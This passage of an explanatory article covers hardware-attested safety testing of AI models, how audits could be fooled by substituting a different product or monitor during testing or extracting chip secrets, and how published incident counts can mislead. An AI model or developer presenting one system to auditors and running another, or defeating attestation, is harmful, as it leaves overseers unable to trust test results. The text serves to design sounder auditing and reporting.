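The auditor supplies the test and the developer supplies the model, both encrypted. The chip takes a fingerprint of the software it loads, runs the test, and signs a statement linking that software to the result. It signs with a secret key tied to the chip, so an outsider can check the signature using the manufacturer's public information. The auditor never gets a copy of the model, and the developer never sees the questions. A prototype ran common safety tests on Llama 3.1, an openly available model from Meta, so the method works at least on a modest scale.

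Qihoo sent testing labs a different product from the one most customers had. If the chips that run a developer's everyday service also reported fingerprints, outsiders could detect this kind of substitution by checking that the tested monitor was the one in use. The check would not have caught Volkswagen, whose cars ran the same software in the laboratory and on the road.

An attested test is also only as good as its questions, and outsiders have to trust the hardware that produces the attestation. Researchers with physical access to machines have extracted secrets from this kind of chip, and a developer has that access in its own data centre. Running the most important tests at a site the developer doesn't control would reduce that risk.

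### What a published count should include

A tamper-proof count of incidents can still mislead people who don't know how the company arrived at it. Consider two invented developers:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents in the year | 4 | 12 |
| AI actions covered | 2 million | 600 million |
| How it looked for failures | Waited for complaints | Searched every transcript, and found 70% of planted failures |
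| Median time to detection | 90 days | 6 days |
| Median time from detection to report | 30 days | 5 days |

Judged by the first row alone, B looks three times as bad as A. The second row reverses this, because A had 2 incidents per million actions and B had 0.02. The third row makes A look even worse. If the planted failures were realistic, B's search finds about 70% of failures, so its true total is probably near 17. Nobody can correct A's total this way, because the share of failures its customers noticed is unknown and may be close to zero.

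Reports need to define what counts as an action, since a company could make its incident rate look better by counting every mouse click. Reporting the number of completed tasks as well would make that harder.

Detection times show how far to trust the most recent figures. If half of A's incidents take more than 90 days to find, a count for January to March published on April 1 will leave out more than half of them, so the latest quarter will look like an improvement. The median detection time is also too low, because it excludes incidents that nobody has found. Developers should therefore restate each quarter's count a year later, and readers should compare only the restated figures.

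Reporting time is worth giving separately, because a stricter legal deadline can shorten it but can't shorten detection.

California's incident reporting form only needs to cover the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. It doesn't need to cover when the developer discovered the incident, how the developer was looking for incidents, or how many actions the search covered. The law sets the four required items as a minimum, so the Office of Emergency Services could probably add the others without waiting for the legislature.
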